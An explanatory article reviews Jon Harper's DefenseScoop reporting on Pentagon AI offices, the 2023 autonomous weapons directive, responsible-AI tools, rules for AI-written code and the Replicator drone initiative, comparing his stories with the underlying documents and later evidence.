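# Jon Harper's Reporting on Pentagon AI, Autonomous Weapons and Drones

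## Who Jon Harper is and what the reporting covers

Jon Harper is a journalist who covers the US Department of Defense (DOD, or the Pentagon), which has used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025. Harper is editor-in-chief of DefenseScoop, a news site about military technology, and earlier worked for its sister site FedScoop and for the magazine *National Defense*. Much of Harper's reporting covers how the Pentagon adopts artificial intelligence, buys drones and governs autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

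Most of these stories rest on a policy document, an official's statement, or a budget or purchasing record, and these sources show different things. A directive shows what the rules are, a general's remark at a conference shows what the general wanted an audience to hear, and a contract notice shows that the department committed money. None of them alone shows that a weapon or software works.

### Career and readership

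*National Defense* is the magazine of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade association for companies that sell to the military. Prowly's *Jon Harper*, an entry in a press database for public-relations staff, lists Harper as the magazine's managing editor. AI was one of many subjects at the magazine. The headlines in the entry cover classified space programs, the F-15EX fighter, aerial refueling, bomb disposal, nonlethal weapons for the Marines and 6G networks.

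By 2022 Harper was writing for FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government. His stories from around that autumn include one on Air Force plans to pair "robotic wingmen" with other aircraft and another on producing drones in bulk for wars of attrition (FedScoop, *Jon Harper* archive). FedScoop's owner, Scoop News Group, launched DefenseScoop on September 13, 2022. In the launch announcement, the company named Harper managing editor and Brandi Vincent and Mark Pomerleau defense reporters, all working under Billy Mitchell, who was already editor-in-chief of FedScoop (Scoop News Group, 2022). Harper has since become editor-in-chief of DefenseScoop, according to DefenseScoop's *Jon Harper* page.

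An editor-in-chief presumably contributes to colleagues' stories too, but outsiders can't tell how much, so the byline is the only safe basis for credit. This matters because Vincent wrote some of DefenseScoop's most informative stories on the Pentagon's AI offices.

All three outlets are trade publications, which cover one industry or area of government for the people who work in it. Scoop News Group said DefenseScoop's intended readers ranged from technology staff in the ranks of the military to the Pentagon's political leaders, along with the companies that supply them. Such readers want to know about appointments, solicitations and contract awards that a general newspaper would pass over. For example, Harper wrote a story about the Air Force's choice of an acting chief data and AI officer, which few national papers would cover.

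### How large the record is

In September 2026, DefenseScoop's *Jon Harper* archive held roughly 600 stories from the previous 44 months or so, about 14 a month. This estimate is based on about eight stories a page across the 77 pages before page 78, which reached back to late January 2023. It leaves out the site's first four months and everything Harper wrote for FedScoop and *National Defense*.

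Not all of the 600 stories concern AI or drones, but six of the eight headlines on the January 2023 page do. Those six include an armed quadcopter the Army was testing for training, a $66 million contract for a microwave weapon against drones, a drone attack on a garrison in Syria that US troops used, and the Pentagon's update of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The other two concern hypersonic missiles and commercial space services. Another page of DefenseScoop's *Jon Harper* archive has a similar mix, with stories on AI in wargaming, a military space project, and the Navy's hope of paying no more than $15 million apiece for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. In autumn 2026, three of Harper's four newest headlines were about drones or defenses against them. The proportion was lower at FedScoop in 2022, where more of the headlines were about procurement,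 nominations and office IT. This is a small sample, but the relevant stories probably number in the hundreds.

Harper writes 14 stories a month while also running a newsroom, so most of them have to be short and written quickly. The archive is therefore most useful as a dated record of Pentagon announcements, and it probably contains few long investigations.

### The AI offices and who covered them

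Much of this coverage concerns a central AI office that the Pentagon has renamed or reorganized several times. The idea came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department's leaders, which in October 2016 recommended a centralized and well-resourced organization for applied AI research. On June 27, 2018, as GovAI's *JAIC* recounts, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memorandum that established the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC. (Roll Call's *Pentagon aims to spread artificial intelligence across military services* (2021) credits Congress with setting up the center, but the founding document was this internal memo.)

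*National Defense* reported on the new center, the JAIC, within its first year, in a story by Harper's colleague Yasmin Tadjdeh. *The Future of AI* (Tadjdeh, 2019) discussed the JAIC alongside Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon effort to build software that sorts through drone footage, and the AI strategy that the department had summarized publicly that February.

The center's first director was Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan. The introduction to DefenseScoop's podcast interview *Jack Shanahan* still mentions his work on Project Maven. Marine Corps Lt. Gen. Michael Groen took over in October 2020 and changed the center's emphasis. He told Roll Call that such a small office could do more as a catalyst for other parts of the department than by developing tools itself.

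Harper's own contribution from this period, *Pentagon Grappling With AI's Ethical Challenges* (Harper, 2020), described a department that wanted AI for everything from back-office work to combat, and that had to settle many ethical questions while rivals pursued the same technology. To show why these questions had become urgent, Harper cited an August 2020 contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. An AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The result proved little about flying a real aircraft, but it explains why officials felt that policy was overdue.

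Congress also pushed for faster progress. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, it had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), made up of business leaders and former government officials. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission's task was to recommend ways to advance AI for the country's security and defense needs. The report was published on March 1, 2021, and is 756 pages long, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI*. In it, the commission warned that China could soon replace the United States as the world leader in AI.

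NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* called for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which meant, among other things, that troops would have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they needed. The commission also wanted federal spending on AI research and development to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, which predates Harper's time at the site, summarized the commission's message as a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war.

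Meanwhile, Groen made a more modest case for the technology. In April 2021, the Biden administration announced a $715 billion defense budget, a cut after inflation. The same day, Groen argued that the savings AI could bring to business systems had become "an economic necessity", according to Defense News' *JAIC director with flat budgets turn to AI to save money* (2021).

In December 2021 the department created the post of chief digital and artificial intelligence officer (CDAO). The abbreviation also came to refer to the officer's new office, which took in the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the chief data office. FedScoop published *JAIC director sees improvement in Pentagon contracting for artificial intelligence capabilities* during this change in 2022, when Harper was writing for the site. In the story, Groen said vendors had been charging the department for things it did not need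 to pay for, and some officials had been giving government data away and then buying it back. The JAIC was now teaching others how to protect the government's intellectual property, though Groen conceded that the giveaways had not entirely stopped.

The story also describes the standing arrangements the JAIC had set up for buying AI. Some were blanket purchase agreements, which fix terms in advance for repeated orders. Others used "other transaction authority", a legal route around much of the ordinary procurement procedure, under which a consortium of vendors bids on projects. The consortium arrangements had allowed small companies to take part even if they could not afford the overhead of normal defense contracting. Until then the center had relied on Army Contracting Command to make the purchases, but Groen said it was "very close" to being able to make them alone. The department had just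 appointed Sharothi Pikar as the CDAO's deputy for acquisitions. Groen said the Pentagon had moved in three years from demonstration projects through adoption to integration. He said that each service was preparing what might be hundreds of AI efforts, and that a shared catalog let one service adapt what another had built.

In August 2025, the commission's target year, the Pentagon reorganized its AI leadership again by putting the CDAO under its research and engineering office. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* objected that this took AI leadership out of the department's top tier and would signal to the military that the technology was still experimental. Pentagon officials answered that the move was a step toward a uniform "AI-first push" and would add no layers of review. The objection concerns signals and incentives,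 so it is hard to test from outside.

By December the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, had a plan for delivering AI. Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*, reported that the administration meant to give users commercial AI products directly, in three categories based on operational needs. This suggests that the move had not turned the office toward laboratory work, at least in intention.

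In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term doesn't change any existing regulation or mark a technical milestone. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised that programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption.

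The office did make less information public. Earlier versions of its website had named a range of officials, but by late November the leadership page showed only two, Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury was no longer in charge of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that the Pentagon uses for command and intelligence work, and that several other senior posts were vacant. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the program. This is a loss for reporters, because a fact that anyone could once look up on an official page now depends on a source whom readers cannot assess.

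Harper's confirmed stories mostly cover related developments rather than this institutional history itself. They include the 2020 piece on ethics, the January 2023 story on the autonomous weapons directive and the story on the Air Force appointment. Vincent covered the aftermath of the 2025 move and the 2026 renaming.

### The owner's events

Scoop News Group also runs conferences at which defense officials speak. It launched DefenseScoop during its own Defense Tech Week, which it advertised as having more than 10,000 attendees and over 40 events. In the announcement, its founder, Goldy Kamali, wrote of "long-standing friendships and relationships" with defense leaders and of events that had given them a platform. In November 2020, Groen and the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, appeared together at FedTalks, one of the company's conferences, according to a Pentagon article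 reposted by MilitarySpot (2020). The company wants officials to accept its invitations, and its reporters cover the same officials' programs, so it has a reason to go easy on them.

Harper's previous employer was in much the same position. NDIA's *National Security AI Conference & Exhibition* (2021), the program for a three-day event held a few weeks after the commission's final report, includes pages on the commission and a list of sponsors and exhibitors. The arrangement is common in this part of the press, but that does not make it harmless.

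The best evidence against soft coverage of the Pentagon is Vincent's story on the Super Intelligence Office, published while Harper was editor-in-chief. In it, a former Pentagon official and a former military officer openly criticized the department's secrecy. FedScoop's contracting story is weak evidence of soft coverage. It quotes only Groen, so the claim that Pentagon contracting had improved comes from the head of an office that was doing the contracting, with no vendor, auditor or critic to test it. But Groen was speaking at a conference run by a rival outlet, C4ISRNET, so the owner's events cannot explain the lack of other sources. A simpler explanation is that a reporter covering a speech on deadline writes down what the speaker said. Neither story shows whether the business side influences coverage, because such pressure would mainly keep stories from being written.

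### Whose opinions the stories carry

Harper writes news reports, and the judgments in them are usually other people's. In his headlines, the Air Force "sees opportunities" for AI in wargaming, a Space Command leader "warns" of failure modes in commercial space services, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks "says" the Pentagon is too slow to get DARPA's technology to the troops. Such stories are useful for learning what officials hoped and feared at a given date, but they give almost no indication of whether Harper agreed.

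Harper comes closest to speaking in his own voice in the 2020 ethics story. He called the ethical questions a "daunting challenge" without attributing the phrase to anyone, and set them against the need to stay ahead of advanced adversaries. Pentagon officials commonly frame the problem the same way, as a difficulty to work through quickly. The story does not make clear how dangerous Harper thinks military AI is.

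## Stories based on policy documents: autonomous weapons rules and responsible AI

A new version of Directive 3000.09 took effect on January 25, 2023, and Harper reported on it the same day in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Harper's story is a good one to check because anyone can compare it with the directive, which is public.

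### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who picks the target. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it, in which case the directive calls it "operator-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows such a weapon to find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Harper's story gives "fire and forget" homing munitions as an example.

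The hard cases involve groups of targets. In the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. So an operator who sends a weapon after one tank column is using it semi-autonomously, while a weapon set to search for any tank of that model is selecting its own targets. Harper quoted the phrase "specific target groups" but left out the new definition, which Paul Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, called the most significant clarification in the directive. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

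The definition still leaves gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

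### The two reviews

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give approval both times. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering before development, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. These approvals are in addition to the ordinary procurement rules.

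For major programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the procurement process. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count.

Before development, the three officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
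- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator;
- the design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
- plans for realistic testing exist, and lawyers have done a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials need results as well as plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

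A weapon that becomes autonomous through modification also needs both approvals, unless an exemption applies. An approved autonomous weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Before the update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had urged the Pentagon to define how the review would handle the retraining of machine learning models. The new clause mentions algorithms but doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a substantial difference.

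Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
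- autonomous weapons that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The 2023 version also set up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members come from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the CDAO, the operational testing office, the general counsel's office and the Joint Staff. The group gathers the information the approving officials need and, when a military service asks, advises on whether a weapon requires the review. It cannot approve or reject anything. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that it would "put the paper package together".

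### An armed drone as an example

Suppose the Air Force has an armed drone whose remote pilot chooses every target, and a company offers software that can choose targets itself. If the software only highlights possible targets and the pilot selects the ones to attack, the drone is still semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But the directive tells the acquisition undersecretary to make sure that programs document this conclusion. Scharre compares the requirement to a box that officials must now check, which makes it harder for a weapon to go unreviewed because nobody asked whether it needed review.

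If the software can select and attack targets without the pilot, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, even if the pilot has an override button and no matter how long the aircraft has been in service. No exemption covers a drone that hunts for enemy vehicles, so the Air Force would have to send a request to the undersecretary for policy through the office that Horowitz ran. It would need the first three approvals before formal development and the second three before using the drone in operations. If a drone were approved for attacking ships at sea and the Air Force later wanted to use it against vehicles in a city, the Air Force would probably have to go through both reviews again.

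A drone is harder to classify if it has the software but the Air Force promises to use it only with a pilot's approval. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to function. Scharre reads the exemption as requiring a review for any weapon with an autonomous mode. That seems right if the operator can switch on autonomy, but it's less clear if only doctrine prevents autonomous use.

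This case is plausible. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire attack on their own, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exempt uses without approval, but they would already have the weapon at that point.

There is also a way around the whole process. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

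### How the story compares with the text

Harper named the right officials at both stages and, apart from a loose phrase or two, described the rule on modified weapons accurately. The story includes the approving officials, the exemptions and the working group, none of which are listed in the Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, so Harper evidently read the directive itself. DefenseScoop asked Horowitz why the directive leaves out cyber weapons. He answered that the 2012 version had left them out too, as far as he knew, and that other policies covered them.

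DefenseScoop added the list of exempt weapons later the same day, according to a note at the end of the story. This fixed an important omission, since the exemptions cover much of what the military would want to build.

A few small errors remain. The story lists the directive as 20 pages long, but it is 24 pages with its glossary and references. The story also groups the nonlethal exemption with others that are "more defensive in nature", although the directive does not limit that exemption to defense.

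The omission of the waiver matters more, because a reader would think that every autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs six signatures. Scharre calls the waiver an "escape clause" and points out that the update made it easier to invoke. The 2012 version joined the officials who could request a waiver with "and", while the 2023 version uses "or", so in theory one official can now request it without the others' agreement.

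### Clarification or change

Horowitz told reporters that the update offered "clarifications and refinements", and Harper reported that it wasn't a radical departure. The story includes no outside expert who confirms or disputes this. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Horowitz likewise said the aim was a common understanding of the policy inside and outside the Pentagon.

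In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), military technology analyst Lauren Kahn largely agrees with Horowitz. She argues that people had misread the old directive, which added a review but neither banned nor authorized any type of weapon. Some outside the department took it for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, while some leaders inside treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to building them. Experts and advocates who spoke to Breaking Defense also thought the revision made the process clearer without imposing major new limits.

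Most of the update clarifies the old directive, but some of the changes are substantive. The old directive required limits on how long a weapon could operate, and the new one adds limits on where it can operate. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

Other changes loosen the rules. The old exemption for supervised defensive weapons required people to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version drops this condition. In Scharre's example, the Pentagon could now put a supervised Aegis, the Navy's air-defense system, on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval. Harper reported that supervised defensive weapons were exempt but did not mention that the exemption had grown.

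Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected mostly to what had stayed the same. The directive still permits weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, and it still allows waivers. It also never defines "appropriate levels" of human judgment or specifies who decides what is appropriate. The US government has defended the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defense and attack drones, but it leaves the officials who apply the policy to decide how much human judgment is enough.

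Human Rights Watch also complained that testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as they should, whereas the old text said it must "ensure" this. Scharre, who views the directive much more favorably, agrees that the requirement is weaker.

Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out civilian harm resulting from damage to infrastructure, because it covers force "against" unintended targets rather than damage to them. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the term. The definition does include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so any gap is probably narrower than the group suggests.

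### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. After the 2023 update, officials stopped saying whether any had. Human Rights Watch reports that at a briefing on January 30, five days after the new directive took effect, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

Vincent, with Harper contributing, covered this silence that October in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The reporters had asked the department about the reviews repeatedly over several months. A spokesperson replied that the Pentagon could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system", and Horowitz gave much the same answer at a conference. The spokesperson had nothing to add when asked whether the silence was official policy.

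The most informative answer came from an unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy, who told DefenseScoop in August 2023, "We have started that process." The expert added that the details were not unclassified and that the department was putting the new version's rigor into practice. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by then, though the remark could refer to preparations for reviews. The department's refusal to comment is not good evidence that it had approved a weapon, because a blanket rule against discussing particular weapons would lead it to refuse either way.

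The October story contains one mistake that Harper's January story avoided. It describes the working group as in charge of senior-level reviews, but the group only supports the officials who conduct them.

Almost three years later, outsiders knew little more. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the US military was deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct Pentagon denial. The directive can't settle the question because it only describes what approval a weapon needs, and the Pentagon doesn't disclose the approvals.

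### The 2026 order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews of it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, but it could have issued one without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. As far as the public can tell, the 2023 rules still apply.

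The memorandum gives mixed signals about what the new version should contain. It tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean shorter reviews or more exemptions. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a weaker standard than the "meaningful human control" that Human Rights Watch wants. Still, the 2023 directive had dropped several references to "control", partly because, as an official told the group, the word raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

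Other signs suggested that the rules might loosen. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

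A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to troops and allies. Gallego asked how the department would limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observed that a fairly obscure policy document had by then moved to the center of a public argument. Harper's 2023 story is therefore more useful than it might have seemed at the time, because it records in plain language the rules that any new version would replace.

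### The Responsible AI Toolkit and the incident repository

The 2023 directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles require people to remain responsible for the AI they build and use, and to take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. People must also understand how the technology works, test it for well-defined uses, and be able to detect unintended behavior and shut a system down. These principles are too general for a program manager to rely on for day-to-day decisions.

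In November 2023, Harper reported on an attempt to make them more practical, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. The department had released a Responsible AI Toolkit, which takes project teams through assessments and tools at each stage of an AI product's life. It included a list of about 70 items, and Harper focused on one that was still being developed, an internal repository of AI incidents and failures from which developers could learn. In the meantime, the toolkit linked to a public database of AI accidents outside the military, such as cars that hit pedestrians and facial recognition that failed.

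It was a good choice of lead. A list like this is dull, and a general reporter might have covered the launch and missed the repository. Several other items were also unfinished, including guidance on responding to incidents, a guide for people buying AI, and a guide for senior leaders reviewing AI projects.

The story shows that officials planned a repository, but not that they built one. It also leaves out who would have to report a failure and whether anyone outside the department would see the entries. The repository's usefulness would depend on these details, because program managers have little reason to volunteer their own mistakes. The public AI database was modeled on aviation databases, which depend on a steady supply of reports.

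### Rules for AI-assisted software

By 2026 the Pentagon also needed rules for code written by AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) described a 37-page instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software". Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the instruction on August 31, and it took effect on September 8. Harper's story appeared six days later.

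The instruction encourages using AI and calls it "a significant force multiplier" for speed and quality. But developers remain fully accountable for the code and must treat whatever an AI writes as "unverified input". AI-written code must go through the same types of review and security testing as code written by hand. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

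Development teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Harper's story compares this record to a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. If a model turned out to introduce a certain kind of flaw, these records would help the department find the affected software.

The instruction also bars staff from entering nonpublic code or technical documents into outside AI services that the department has not approved. For approved services, officials want contracts to guarantee that vendors will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models.

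Harper quoted the instruction at length and interviewed nobody. This is a sensible way to get the details of new rules right, but it leaves practical questions unasked. The value of human approval depends on how much code each reviewer has to read, and AI can produce code much faster than people can check it. A developer or software tester could have told Harper whether teams had enough staff to review it. Harper observed that the document "suggested that personnel could be on the hook" if things went badly. That is a fair reading of "fully accountable", though none of the passages Harper quoted specifies a penalty.

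## Stories based on what officials said: Replicator and other promises

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, under which the Pentagon would field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Officials rarely promise both a number and a date, so Harper's Replicator stories are easier than most to compare with what happened later.

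An on-the-record statement can establish what an official committed to and when, but not that a factory will deliver on time or that a weapon works. Officials often speak before anyone knows these things, and they have reasons to sound confident.

### How Replicator worked

Hicks wanted large numbers of cheap systems to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), the Pentagon also hoped to make enemies use expensive interceptors against cheap drones.

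The military services nominated projects already under way for Replicator, and Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose some of them to speed up. Replicator was not a program with its own budget line, and the services still did most of the buying. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work.

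DIU had recently become more powerful. In April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, to run it and report directly to him. Congress then gave DIU $983 million for fiscal year 2024. These details come from *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 history of Replicator by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, the speechwriter who proposed the initiative's name.

According to Harper's stories, the Pentagon saved time on Replicator mainly by running approvals in parallel. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm in turn that the military needs a system, passing a memo from office to office. For Replicator, officials settled the matter together on one secure call.

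### Harper's stories from the first months

Two weeks after the announcement, Harper's DefenseScoop article *Can industry deliver for Replicator?* (2023) covered a conference appearance by William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief. "It depends what is actually selected," LaPlante told reporters. He wanted the department to consider how complex each system was, how close it was to production, and what each unit would cost once development was paid for.

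LaPlante's answer was hard to get wrong, but it was useful because production capacity was a real constraint, as he had suggested. The Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* later reported that the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, and that over half would be the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on impact. Ukraine was already using the Switchblade, but Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, recalled at a Brookings Institution event that the manufacturer had been making it only in single digits.

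LaPlante also said that officials announce figures like "thousands" to show investors that a prototype will lead to large orders. Hicks and Sherman add that they wanted the public goal to deter China and push the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Hicks's promise was therefore both a forecast and an attempt to persuade.

On November 21, 2023, Harper reported from a Defense Writers Group meeting that Hicks would choose the first Replicator candidates within about three weeks (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon about to pick systems for Replicator initiative*). She said most would cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which ruled out collaborative combat aircraft, the much more expensive drones that fly alongside fighter jets. She also warned that the department might not name its choices, because it wanted to create "dilemmas" for China.

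Harper followed up in early January 2024 with DefenseScoop's *Hicks picks Replicator capabilities; Pentagon to brief key lawmakers*. Pentagon spokesperson Eric Pahon said Hicks had chosen "capabilities — not particular systems". For example, she might have chosen loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, without choosing a particular company's drone. An anonymous official said there were "a handful" of categories.

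Hicks and Sherman give a different account in their history, writing that Hicks approved the first "capabilities and systems" that December. Either Pahon overstated the distinction or Hicks and Sherman blurred it, and Harper had no way to check at the time.

The January story also quoted Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House select committee on China. Gallagher, the most skeptical source in the three stories, had worried that Replicator would take money from munitions needed in the Pacific and that Hicks's first speech "didn't have a plan behind it". Conversations with Hicks and Beck had since given him hope, but he said Congress and the Pentagon would have to work together to meet the "very ambitious" timeline.

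Harsher criticism was available at an October 2023 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee, where one speaker complained that Congress, industry and the public still had no details. Military analyst Bill Greenwalt testified that the Pentagon's acquisition system could meet such timelines only in very limited circumstances.

According to an editor's note at the end of the January story, an earlier version mentioned a particular weapon as an example of what the department could choose. DefenseScoop removed the reference so that readers would not think Pentagon leaders favored that weapon. This was a sensible correction for a publication whose readers include defense contractors. The note does not identify the weapon or indicate whether anyone had complained.

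### The cost estimate

In November, Hicks told reporters it was too early to give an exact total, but she expected Replicator to cost "something like less than 0.5% of the defense budget". Harper noted that the administration had requested $842 billion for fiscal 2024. Half a percent of that is about $4.2 billion, and Harper inferred that the first round of systems could cost "a few billion dollars".

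In March 2024, Hicks disclosed a much lower figure of about $1 billion over two years, split roughly equally. At $500 million a year, Replicator would cost about 0.06% of the $842 billion request. Hicks's earlier statement was true, but the ceiling she gave was more than eight times the annual cost. Harper's arithmetic was correct, but he mistakenly treated an upper limit as a guide to the likely cost, though his "could" was a fair hedge.

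Hicks probably had a better cost estimate when she spoke. According to her own history, her team had estimated before the launch that the first year would cost about $500 million and was confident it could find another $500 million for the second. Hicks and Sherman concede that disclosing the total and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

The $1 billion figure also fits what Hicks said about unit prices. Spread over 2,500 to 3,000 systems, it comes to $333,000 to $400,000 each. The true average would be lower, because some of the money went to software that lets drones work together.

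The Pentagon's actual spending is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service lists a $300 million request to move existing funds, $200 million in 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for 2025. These add up to $1 billion, but two of the three were requests. Congress never passed a regular 2025 defense budget, but a July 2025 law included $500 million for a purpose that closely matched Replicator's. Hicks and Sherman also reveal that the Pentagon and Congress agreed to publicly acknowledge only an approximate figure for 2024, which was lower than the real one.

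### Hundreds or thousands

The Pentagon probably missed its target, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department had fielded only hundreds of systems by that summer. It attributed that claim to "one former defense official" and did not do its own count.

The official was probably T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator's first phase at DIU. At the August 21 event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Allen said the team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier. He said thousands more were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line", and he considered this a win.

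So "hundreds" seems to be the total around June, not at the deadline. Responsible Statecraft later cited the Congressional Research Service for the claim that only hundreds had materialized by August, without mentioning that the figure came from a single former official. To reach even 2,000 by the end of August, manufacturers would have needed to deliver far more in about ten weeks than they had in the previous year, which seems unlikely, though no public count rules it out.

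Hicks and Sherman defend Replicator, writing that it was on track when they left office in January 2025. They "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by August, but they suggest Replicator may have reached its goal since then. They also mention reports that high winds and wildfires in California had disrupted production at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade.

Their larger argument is that Replicator was supposed to show that the Pentagon could move faster, as well as to buy drones. The next administration continued the work under a new group within Special Operations Command, and in December 2025 the US commander in the Pacific described Replicator as "very much alive". The Washington Times (2025) similarly suggested that Replicator might eventually be credited with speeding up procurement reform, but also reported that turf wars and infighting had slowed it.

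This defense is plausible, but it comes from the official who made the promise and the person who wrote her speeches. They also judge Replicator by a change in culture instead of by the goal of "thousands by August 2025." Replicator could clearly fail to meet that goal, but almost any later drone program could count as evidence of a change in culture.

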